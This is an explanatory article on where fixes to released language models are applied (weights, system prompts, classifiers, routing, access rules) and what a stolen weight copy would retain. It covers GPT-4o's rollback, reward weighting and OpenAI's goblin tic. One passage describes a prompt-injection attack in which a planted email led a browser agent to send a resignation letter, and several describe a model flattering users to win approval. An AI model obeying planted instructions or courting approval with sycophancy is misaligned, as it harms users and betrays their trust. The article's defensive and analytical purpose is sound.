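# Where post-release fixes to AI models are applied: in the weights, in prompts and filters, or in the product

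## What a deployed model is made of, and where a fix can be applied

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it turns input into output. People who use ChatGPT or Claude reach the model through a product that checks who is asking, screens the request, puts the developer's instructions in front of it and screens the answer. When a released model misbehaves, the developer can correct the fault in the weights or in any of these parts of the product, and the user may notice no difference between one fix and another.

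Where a fix is applied matters much more once someone has copied the weights without permission. Any copy made after a fix to the weights includes that fix, but fixes to the surrounding product remain only in the developer's version.

A developer may change the prompt and then the weights in quick succession to fix the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that late on the Sunday after the release, staff changed the instructions that ChatGPT places before each conversation, which left the weights unchanged. On the Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which replaced the weights and took around 24 hours.

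### The path of one request

Suppose a person types a question about a cough medicine into a chat app.

The service first checks the account. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to make users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or an identity card lowers the risk further. In its documentation of safety checks for GPT-5, OpenAI also asks these companies to attach a stable identifier to each end user. After a clear policy violation, it can block that identifier, so that every later request from the same person returns an error. Access rules can also let vetted users do more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted security defenders.

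The next component is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that inspects requests or answers and can block or redirect them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several ways to build one. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, or train a model for that single job. The design that needs the least computation is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A system can also send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company deeplearning.ai, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can hand a flagged prompt to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8,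 with a notice to the user.

If the question about cough medicine passes, the product adds a system prompt, which is text written by the developer that the model reads before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic revises it from time to time to improve the answers. The revisions do not apply to the API, which programmers use to send requests to the model directly. The same weights can therefore behave differently in the apps and over the API. In Anthropic's measurements for the Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than over the API with no system prompt.

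The harness is the program that runs around all this and manages the model's context, tools and settings. It might let the model search the web for the medicine's leaflet, or cut old messages when the conversation grows too long. Settings alone can matter a good deal. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel on each answer, and it tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the setting could change the risks. Some products also contain a router. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, and smaller versions took over once a user had reached the usage limit. From here on, "harness" includes the router.

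RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent weight theft, describes weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Training sets them in stages. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the company starts with a model pre-trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good responses. The model then writes its own responses, which are scored using a set of reward signals, and each round of training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Habits the model learns this way, including refusing certain requests, are stored in the weights and work without outside help.

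Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Anthropic calls its checkpoints snapshots and reports test results for the final one unless it says otherwise. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, for testing. So "the model" can mean any of several files that do not all behave alike.

An output classifier then checks the answer. In the simplest arrangement, which OpenAI describes for image generation in ChatGPT, a monitor checks the input text and images, and then the finished picture before the user sees it. For text, the checking can start before the answer is complete. In higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, the system pauses the output while a second check examines the content, and then either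 blocks the answer or lets it continue. Accounts that trigger such systems often enough may face closer review, tighter blocking or a ban, which leads back to the access check at the start.

### A notation for the parts

A short formula holds these parts together:

`y = F_out( M_θ( s, h, F_in(x) ) )`, under an access rule `A`

Here x is the user's request and y is what the user receives. M is the model, θ is its weights, s is the system prompt, and h is the harness with its tools and settings. F_in and F_out are the classifiers applied to the input and the output. The access rule A determines whether a given user can use the system at all, and sometimes which s, h or F that user gets. In a fallback, F_in swaps θ for the weights of another model.

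The formula simplifies real systems. An agent, a model that works through a long task with tools, runs M many times, and each result becomes part of the next input. Classifiers that read activations work while M is running, rather than before or after it, but they are still separate from M. OpenAI trains and tunes them again for each model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for every new model version. A developer who changes θ may therefore have to change F as well, even if nothing was wrong with F.

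The Frontier Model Forum's classification of safeguards fits the notation fairly well. Capability limits (such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data) and behavioural training both act on θ. Detection and intervention act on F. Access control acts mostly on A, although its limits on a model's permissions and tools belong to h. The Forum doesn't give the system prompt a separate category, but it needs one here because a developer can rewrite it in an evening, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

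A fix is a change to one or more of θ, s, h, F_in, F_out and A, made after public release to correct a behaviour that the developer or its users judged faulty. The GPT-4o repair first changed s, then restored θ to an earlier value.

### The sorting test

To find out whether a fix lies in the weights, ask one question: would the checkpoint file, run alone, behave differently after the fix?

"Alone" means on an ordinary server, with no system prompt, no classifiers and none of the developer's product code. The test runs the same requests through the checkpoint that the developer served before the fix and the one it served afterwards. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the test has to compare how often the faulty behaviour occurs over many runs. If that rate has changed, the fix is at least partly in θ. If the developer changed only the prompt or a classifier, the two checkpoint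 files are identical and the test is unnecessary.

Only someone who has both files can run the test as stated, but developers publish results from similar tests. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards. It also ran jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving help it has been trained to refuse, directly on the model without the production classifiers. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about severe biological risks, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because no filter was running, a gap that large has to come mostly from the weights. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, since the attacks had been designed to beat the earlier models.

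Conversely, two products can behave differently with the same θ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A customer who switched from one to the other would see different refusals, even though the checkpoint file would be the same.

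Some measures involve both θ and A. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can shift, and that the model refuses a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The ability to be stricter is in θ, but A determines when it is used. The test still works if we apply it to each change separately. Training the stricter boundary into the model alters the checkpoint, whereas adding a thousand accounts to the flagged list does not.

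### What a stolen copy contains

In this analysis, a stolen copy means the weights θ as they stood on one date. We assume the thief has taken the checkpoint then in service, can read and run it, and has taken nothing else. A real theft could differ. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, so a thief without the key couldn't use the file. A thief with wide access to a company's systems might also take the system prompt and the classifiers, or might take a helpful-only version instead of the one the public uses.

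A model whose developer deliberately publishes the weights is the closest thing to a stolen copy that anyone can examine openly. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it warned that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing requests, and that it could not then add further mitigations or revoke access. Businesses that wanted the protections built into OpenAI's own products would in some cases have to rebuild them, but a thief could leave them out. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI prepared gpt-oss knowing that the weights would be used without those protections, while a model meant to stay behind an API may depend more on its filters.

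### Where the fault is, and where the fix is

A model may give a wrong answer because of something it learned, an error in its system prompt, or product code that feeds it the wrong document. The developer can fix a fault somewhere other than where it arose. Whether a stolen copy of the model still has the fault therefore depends on where the fault arose and where it was fixed. If the fix changed the weights, it also depends on whether the copy was stolen before or after the change. The four outcomes that matter are easier to compare using an invented example, in which a model has learned in training to state double the safe dose of a children's cough medicine.

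- The copy has the fix. The developer retrains the model in March, and a thief takes the new checkpoint in April. The copy states the right dose.
- The copy lacks the fix because the weights changed later. The thief takes the checkpoint in February, a month before the retraining, and the copy goes on doubling the dose.
- The copy keeps the fault and never had the fix, which sat outside the weights. The developer leaves θ as it is and writes the correct dose into the system prompt. The app now answers correctly, and the copy, run without that prompt, does not.
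- The copy has neither fault nor fix, because both sat outside the weights. Here the model knew the right dose all along, but someone had typed a wrong one into the system prompt, and the developer deletes the line.

The date of the theft matters only if the developer changed the weights, θ. If the developer corrected the dose only in the system prompt, a thief who steals the weights a year later still gets the faulty ones, unless the developer has trained the correction into them by then.

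The list omits one combination, in which a developer retrains a model to cope with a fault that lies elsewhere, such as a search tool that returns garbled dates. A copy of the retrained weights would then include a fix for a problem that might not occur where the copy is used. Faults can also have more than one source. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, which affected the weights, had combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. Those memories are stored outside the checkpoint, so a copy of that GPT-4o version would have had the learned tendency without them.

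Only changes made after release count as fixes here. This excludes the classifiers Fable 5 launched with and much of the work on Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably before the public could use it. A later change to a launch safeguard does count. For example, if a classifier blocks harmless questions about cough medicine and the developer loosens it a month after release, that is a fix to F_in, and the checkpoint does not change.

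## Retraining and rollback: fixes that change which weights are served

A developer can change the weights it serves by training new ones or by going back to a checkpoint it served before. Both count as fixes in θ under the sorting test because they put a different file on the servers. Someone who stole the weights before the fix can't have the retrained file, but may already have the checkpoint that a rollback restores.

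### How a developer retrains a released model

To retrain a released model, the developer usually keeps the pre-trained model and repeats or extends the later stages of training, known together as post-training. OpenAI says each major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, often with many small adjustments that staff tested separately and then combined into one model.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from ideal answers written by people or by existing models. The developer can correct a particular fault by adding prompts that trigger it to the training data, each paired with the right response.

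Meta repeatedly retrained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators read conversations, marked the two most common failures (refusals of harmless requests and repeated stock phrases) and rewrote poor replies. Meta added these labels and rewrites to the training data for the next version. It trained 15 versions and released eight to the public, starting in July 2024. Over the project, the rate at which the model broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight public versions also raised engagement, the project's main goal.

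The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's own answers. Many of these signals come from reward models, which are trained to predict a score, such as how helpful an expert would find the answer.

OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The company says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that comes out of training. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

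`R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …`

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w sets how much that signal counts. The developer chooses these mixing weights for the training run, and they are separate from the model's own weights θ. Once training has finished, changing a mixing weight has no effect on θ until the developer trains again.

### How a thumbs-up signal can reverse the reward

Suppose a user says he will quit his job tomorrow and put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and asks whether that is brave. Answer A is to ask how many months of rent he could cover and suggest that he wait, and answer B is to congratulate him.

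The scores here are invented. The primary signal, which measures accuracy and good sense, gives A 0.8 and B 0.6. The developer then adds a second signal, which predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up and gives A 0.4 and B 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs-up | Reward for A | Reward for B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | A |
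| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | B |

In the last row, for example, A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the thumbs-up signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, B overtakes A when 0.5w > 0.2(1 − w), which means w is above about 0.29. Training then pushes the model towards congratulating people. At lower values of w, it still favours the candid answer, though by less than before.

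Two changes that each look harmless can do damage together. With the same numbers as before, suppose another team adds a friendliness signal, also weighted 0.2, that scores the two answers exactly as the thumbs-up signal does. Each team tests its change alone and sees A win by 0.72 to 0.66. With both signals included, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.6, and B wins. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in the GPT-4o update had similarly combined to weaken the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Accounts of the cause differ, however.

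Meta published an experiment with real mixing weights in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, called a Love Reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than combining three scores for one answer, as in the restaurant example.

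In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 model received 9.7% more Love Reactions than the baseline and the 0.3 model 28% more. Both scored somewhat lower on safety and helpfulness, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3. The replies became more positive and bubbly, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for Love Reactions, the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The Love model also tended to give proper refusals low scores, since people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but this helped little, so they relied on the safety reward instead.

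Nie and colleagues were more cautious with user signals. They tried five, including hearts and written feedback, and kept two: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. They used these two only to select fine-tuning examples from answers the model had already written. They regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

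A developer can also combine rewards so that a high score on one doesn't offset a low score on another. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's safety training, describes a scheme in which an answer with a safety score of zero earns no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer earns little. This protects against a model learning to please users by giving them dangerous instructions. It would probably do less about Answer B, because most safety graders would pass an answer that congratulates a man on a restaurant, even though it is bad advice.

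A training run like Meta's is fairly quick. Han and colleagues needed 256 H100s, which are Nvidia processors built for AI, for one to two days. But the developer also has to gather the data first and test the result, so a fix in the weights normally takes far longer than an edit to a prompt.

### The GPT-5 update on mental distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began serving ChatGPT users a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the update was meant to better recognise people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the models' responses. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour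 in such conversations and used them to teach and grade the model.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version (gpt-5-oct-3) with the 15 August version (gpt-5-aug-15). For each of the three areas, OpenAI also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations and estimated how much less often bad responses occurred in live traffic. The fourth column below is calculated from the two scores before it.

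| Area | Compliant, 15 August | Compliant, 3 October | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | about 90% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | about 60% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 95% | about 80% |

The test scores are the best evidence about the weights. They compare two named versions of one model on the same kind of input, which is close to the sorting test, and no router chooses which model answers. OpenAI does not state in the addendum what system prompt the versions ran with, so s may have contributed slightly. But a jump from 27% to 92% is too large to attribute to s without some sign of a major prompt change, and OpenAI states in the release notes that it trained the model for this.

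The scores do not measure how often ChatGPT had failed its users. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The same guides also shaped both the training and the grading, so a model could learn to satisfy the graders better than it helps people. Clinicians, whose judgement was more independent, found 39–52% fewer undesired responses across the three areas than with GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is an older model, their figures cannot show how much the October retraining added to GPT-5. The clinicians reached the same verdict on only 71–77% of responses.

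The reductions measured in live traffic, which OpenAI summarises as 65–80%, may partly result from changes outside the weights. OpenAI had widened access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take a break in long sessions and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For self-harm, it credits "additional safeguards" together with the improved model. For the other two areas, it credits the model update, and a footnote gives the 15 August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. This suggests that OpenAI compared models, but it does not explain how it treated rerouted conversations.

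Routing could matter here because it changed on the same day. ChatGPT had been sending conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models. From 3 October, it sent these conversations to the retrained GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI said the retrained model did as well on questions of this kind as GPT-5 Thinking. A router can lower a failure rate without retraining any model. If one model fails in 10% of sensitive conversations and another in 2%, moving half of the first model's conversations to the second lowers the failure rate across those conversations from 10% to 6%.

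Rates in live traffic are also harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warns that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly for events this rare.

Retraining for one purpose changed the model's behaviour in other areas too. The share of acceptable responses on a test of sexually exploitative content rose from 78.5% to 91.0%, and resistance to a standard set of jailbreaks improved in all four categories, though OpenAI may have included other safety training in the same update. Some results got slightly worse. The score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a drop small enough to be noise. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. On a test that combines text with images, the score for attack planning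 fell from 100% to 99.5%.

A thief who copied GPT-5 Instant on 1 October, before that month's update, would have the weights that scored 27% on the mental health test. A copy of the updated weights would score 92% but be slightly less factually accurate.

### Training the Atlas agent against attacks

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode in which the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. This exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the model reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update, announced on 22 December 2025, that combined a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it.

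OpenAI first built an automated attacker by training a language model with reinforcement learning to find injections that work. The attacker writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the instruction and reruns the simulation several times before it produces a final version.

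One of its successful attacks planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated its text as an instruction and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Other attacks got the agent to carry out harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the best attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeeded, so that it would learn to ignore planted instructions and continue the user's task. This adversarial training produced a new checkpoint, which OpenAI said it had already released to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used the attack records in its work on monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other system protections. In the previous section's notation, the response could include changes to θ, F, s and h.

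OpenAI gives no attack success rates for the old and new checkpoints, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the other safeguards. The sorting test would also need a small adjustment here, because a browser agent run entirely alone has no pages to read. A tester would have to run both checkpoints in the same plain browser, without OpenAI's monitoring or instructions, and count how often each followed the commands in a planted email.

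OpenAI expects to repeat this cycle because it thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company says its automated attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see reasoning that users are not shown. Anyone running a stolen checkpoint of the agent could read that reasoning too.

### The GPT-4o update and its rollback

Retraining had itself produced the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025. The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

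- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April.** OpenAI rolled out the update. Its release note promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories, and a more proactive manner.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April.** Staff watched early use and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly.
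- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The work took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback had finished overnight for free users and would finish later that day for paying ones.

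During both the rollout and the rollback, OpenAI served two sets of weights under one name. Account type partly determined which set a user got on the Monday or Tuesday.

OpenAI's rollback restored an earlier checkpoint and created no new weights. A copy taken on 20 April, before the update, would therefore match a copy of the model in service on 30 April, after the rollback. A copy of the updated checkpoint taken on 26 April is sycophantic, and the following night's prompt change does not fix it. A thief who got into OpenAI's storage could still find the updated checkpoint there after OpenAI had withdrawn it from service.

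Rollback works only if the developer has an earlier checkpoint without the fault, or with much less of it, which may not exist if the model has had the fault since its first release. Restoring GPT-4o's earlier version was only a partial fix. OpenAI described that version as having "more balanced" behaviour, but said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was still testing new fixes, including changes to its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The rollback also gave up any real improvements in the withdrawn checkpoint, such as the promised gains in science and mathematics.

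Five weeks later, on 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was also rolling back a smaller model, o4-mini. It had deployed the withdrawn version less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's responses. Automated monitoring, a safeguard outside the weights, had detected a rise in content flags, which pointed to a possible fault in the weights. OpenAI fixed the problem by serving the older weights again.

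### Updates under one name and versions that stay fixed

Whether a fix to the weights is visible to users depends partly on how the developer names its models. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly while keeping the same name in ChatGPT. By May 2025, a year after launch, it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It sometimes gave few details about what had changed. In August 2024, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the latest version but that it could not yet explain exactly how the responses differed.

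The update of 3 October 2025 followed the same pattern, with OpenAI replacing the weights behind GPT-5 Instant but keeping the name. OpenAI probably did this again in March 2026. It released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, and on 16 March it announced an update to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". On the same day, OpenAI's *Changelog* for programmers recorded that the name gpt-5.3-chat-latest now pointed to the latest model in ChatGPT. This makes new weights likely, although OpenAI did not explain how it had reduced the phrases. The word "update" alone would be poor evidence of new weights, since in May 2025 OpenAI used the heading "Improvement to GPT-4o" for a change in system instructions.

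Programmers who build on OpenAI's models can choose a name that OpenAI switches to newer versions over time or one that stays with the same version. According to OpenAI's documentation, chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to whichever GPT-4o version ChatGPT was then using. Its successor is chat-latest, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says the company will regularly update the underlying model. The changelog lists such updates on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. For products that need to behave consistently, OpenAI recommends its main numbered models instead.

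OpenAI also releases versions with a date in the name. In January 2026 it switched the name gpt-realtime-mini, used for a small voice model, from the 6 October 2025 version to the 15 December version. Programmers could still use the October version by specifying its full dated name. If the December version corrected a fault, programs using the short name received the correction automatically, while those specifying the October version kept using the old weights.

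Anthropic has a stricter rule for its API. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it gives each updated version a new ID. The IDs of older models included a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and Anthropic promised that a model with a given date was identical on every platform and would not change. Older models also had shorter aliases, which moved to the newest dated version. IDs have had no date since the 4.6 generation, but Anthropic says that a name such as claude-opus-5 still refers to one fixed set of weights.

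Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to release the GPT-5 distress update as a new model. Customers who didn't switch to the new ID would have kept the old behaviour until Anthropic retired the old model. Updating a model in place gets a fix to everyone sooner, but it also spreads a bad update sooner, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

The rule also limits how Anthropic can fix a model that customers already use under a given ID, because any correction must leave the weights and configuration unchanged. Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each fragment of text from the model's predictions, can change while the ID stays the same. It tells customers that such a change is the most likely cause if they notice a sudden difference in a stable model.

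In February 2026 OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and noted that "Model and model weights are unchanged." In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns pictures into a form the model can use, to correct a small bug. OpenAI kept the model's name. This case is harder to classify because OpenAI did not say whether the update changed the encoder's weights or ordinary code.

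These policies affect any count of fixes. A search for update notices will find OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Instant, but a similar repair by Anthropic would appear as the launch of a new model, mixed in with every other change since the last one. A low count of weight fixes for a company with fixed versions may therefore reflect how it names its models more than how it trains them.

The name of a stolen copy also identifies its weights more precisely if the developer never changes the weights served under that name. A file described only as "GPT-4o" could hold any version that OpenAI served in ChatGPT between May 2024 and February 2026, when it retired the model there, including the sycophantic version of late April 2025. If Anthropic keeps to its rule, a copy of the model served as claude-opus-5 can hold only one set of weights, whenever it was stolen.

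## System prompt fixes, and when they move into later training

A developer can change the system prompt, the text given to the model before each conversation, without changing the model's weights. A short instruction there can suppress a fault that remains in the weights. Drew Breunig (2025), a writer who compares successive versions of Claude's prompts, calls such instructions hot-fixes. OpenAI's overnight patch for GPT-4o was one. A hot-fix reaches users quickly, but the fault can come back wherever the instruction is missing.

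### How a few lines of text change the output

A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. At each step it uses its weights to give every possible token a score z, which depends on all the text so far: the system prompt, the user's message and the answer up to that point. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

`p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)`

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Every score depends on the system prompt s, so editing s changes the probabilities without changing θ.

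Suppose a model is explaining why a program crashed, and its next word will be "bug", "goblin" or "problem". The developer adds an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins. The scores in this example are invented.

| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bug | 2.0 | 52% | 2.0 | 76% |
| goblin | 1.5 | 32% | −2.5 | 1% |
| problem | 0.8 | 16% | 0.8 | 23% |

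Deleting the instruction would restore the earlier probabilities exactly, because reading a prompt leaves no trace in the weights.

The instruction works because the developer has trained the model to follow instructions. Without that training, a sentence about goblins might well make the model more likely to use the word. A model's response to a prompt therefore depends on its weights, so a hot-fix written for one model can fail in the next.

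Prompts can create whole features as well as remove a word. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that OpenAI used custom system instructions to build ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem instead of solving it.

A prompt fix can go out within hours because the developer only has to edit the text, test it and deploy it, without gathering training data or training a new checkpoint. But the instructions take up space. Breunig put Claude 4's full system prompt at about 23,000 tokens, over 11% of what the model could take in at once. Instructions can also cause new faults. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Breunig complains that Fable 5 packed curt points into dense paragraphs, and he partly blames an instruction that discouraged bulleted lists. Anthropic relaxed that instruction for Fable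 5.1.

Fixes made in the system prompts of Anthropic's apps do not apply over the API. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that some of the model's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that it could improve in some areas of child safety. The company says updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these problems. A business that builds its own app on Fable 5 would have to write similar instructions itself. Anthropic probably made these updates before launch, in which case they are not post-release fixes, but they likewise change how the app behaves without changing the weights.

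In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt, and the model gave the right one. It still gave the right date when he added his own system prompt. He concluded that OpenAI was probably inserting a hidden prompt, in which case an API request does not always test the weights alone.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one fault through several models and describes a prompt fix and a training fix for it. The models had a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors.

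OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

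Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a link to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could pick in ChatGPT. Its system prompt called for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5).

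The Nerdy prompt explained part of this. To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

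OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also appeared without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In a hypothetical case, they might double from 2% to 4% of answers with the prompt, and from 0.02% to about 0.04% of answers without it. All the personalities use the same weights, so a reward given under one can change the others.

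OpenAI then reinforced the habit by reusing model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of these answers mentioned creatures, which trained the model to mention them more often. Staff found many references to goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

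OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the behavior spread from Nerdy training. The audit of the reward and the contents of the fine-tuning data make this explanation convincing. The parallel rises alone would not prove it, since some other reward for whimsical writing could have raised both rates.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses fell. This removed a prompt that had encouraged the habit but did not change GPT-5.4's weights. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Those two changes affect only weights trained afterwards.

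GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt, another name for a system prompt. The instruction, which Willison quotes, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI could presumably have retrained GPT-5.5, but that would have been a lot of work to fix a mostly harmless habit. OpenAI probably added the instruction before releasing GPT-5.5, although released models had shown the fault since at least GPT-5.1.

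OpenAI published a command for users who missed the creatures. It removes the lines mentioning goblins from Codex's instructions and starts the program with the rest. Running it changes s but not θ, which is on OpenAI's servers. If the goblins return, the weights already had the tendency and the instruction was suppressing it. OpenAI did not report how often the creatures appeared with and without the instruction. ChatGPT provides stronger evidence that the tendency is in the weights, because GPT-5.5 used the creature words there more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5.

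A model run from stolen GPT-5.5 weights would therefore tend to mention goblins, whether the theft happened before or after OpenAI wrote the instruction. A later model trained on the filtered data should mention them less, but OpenAI's account includes no results from such a model.

### Grok: faulty prompts and a prompt patch

The goblin fault was in the weights, and OpenAI used a prompt to suppress it. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a prompt seems to have twice caused faults in Grok, the chatbot that answers users on Musk's social network, X.

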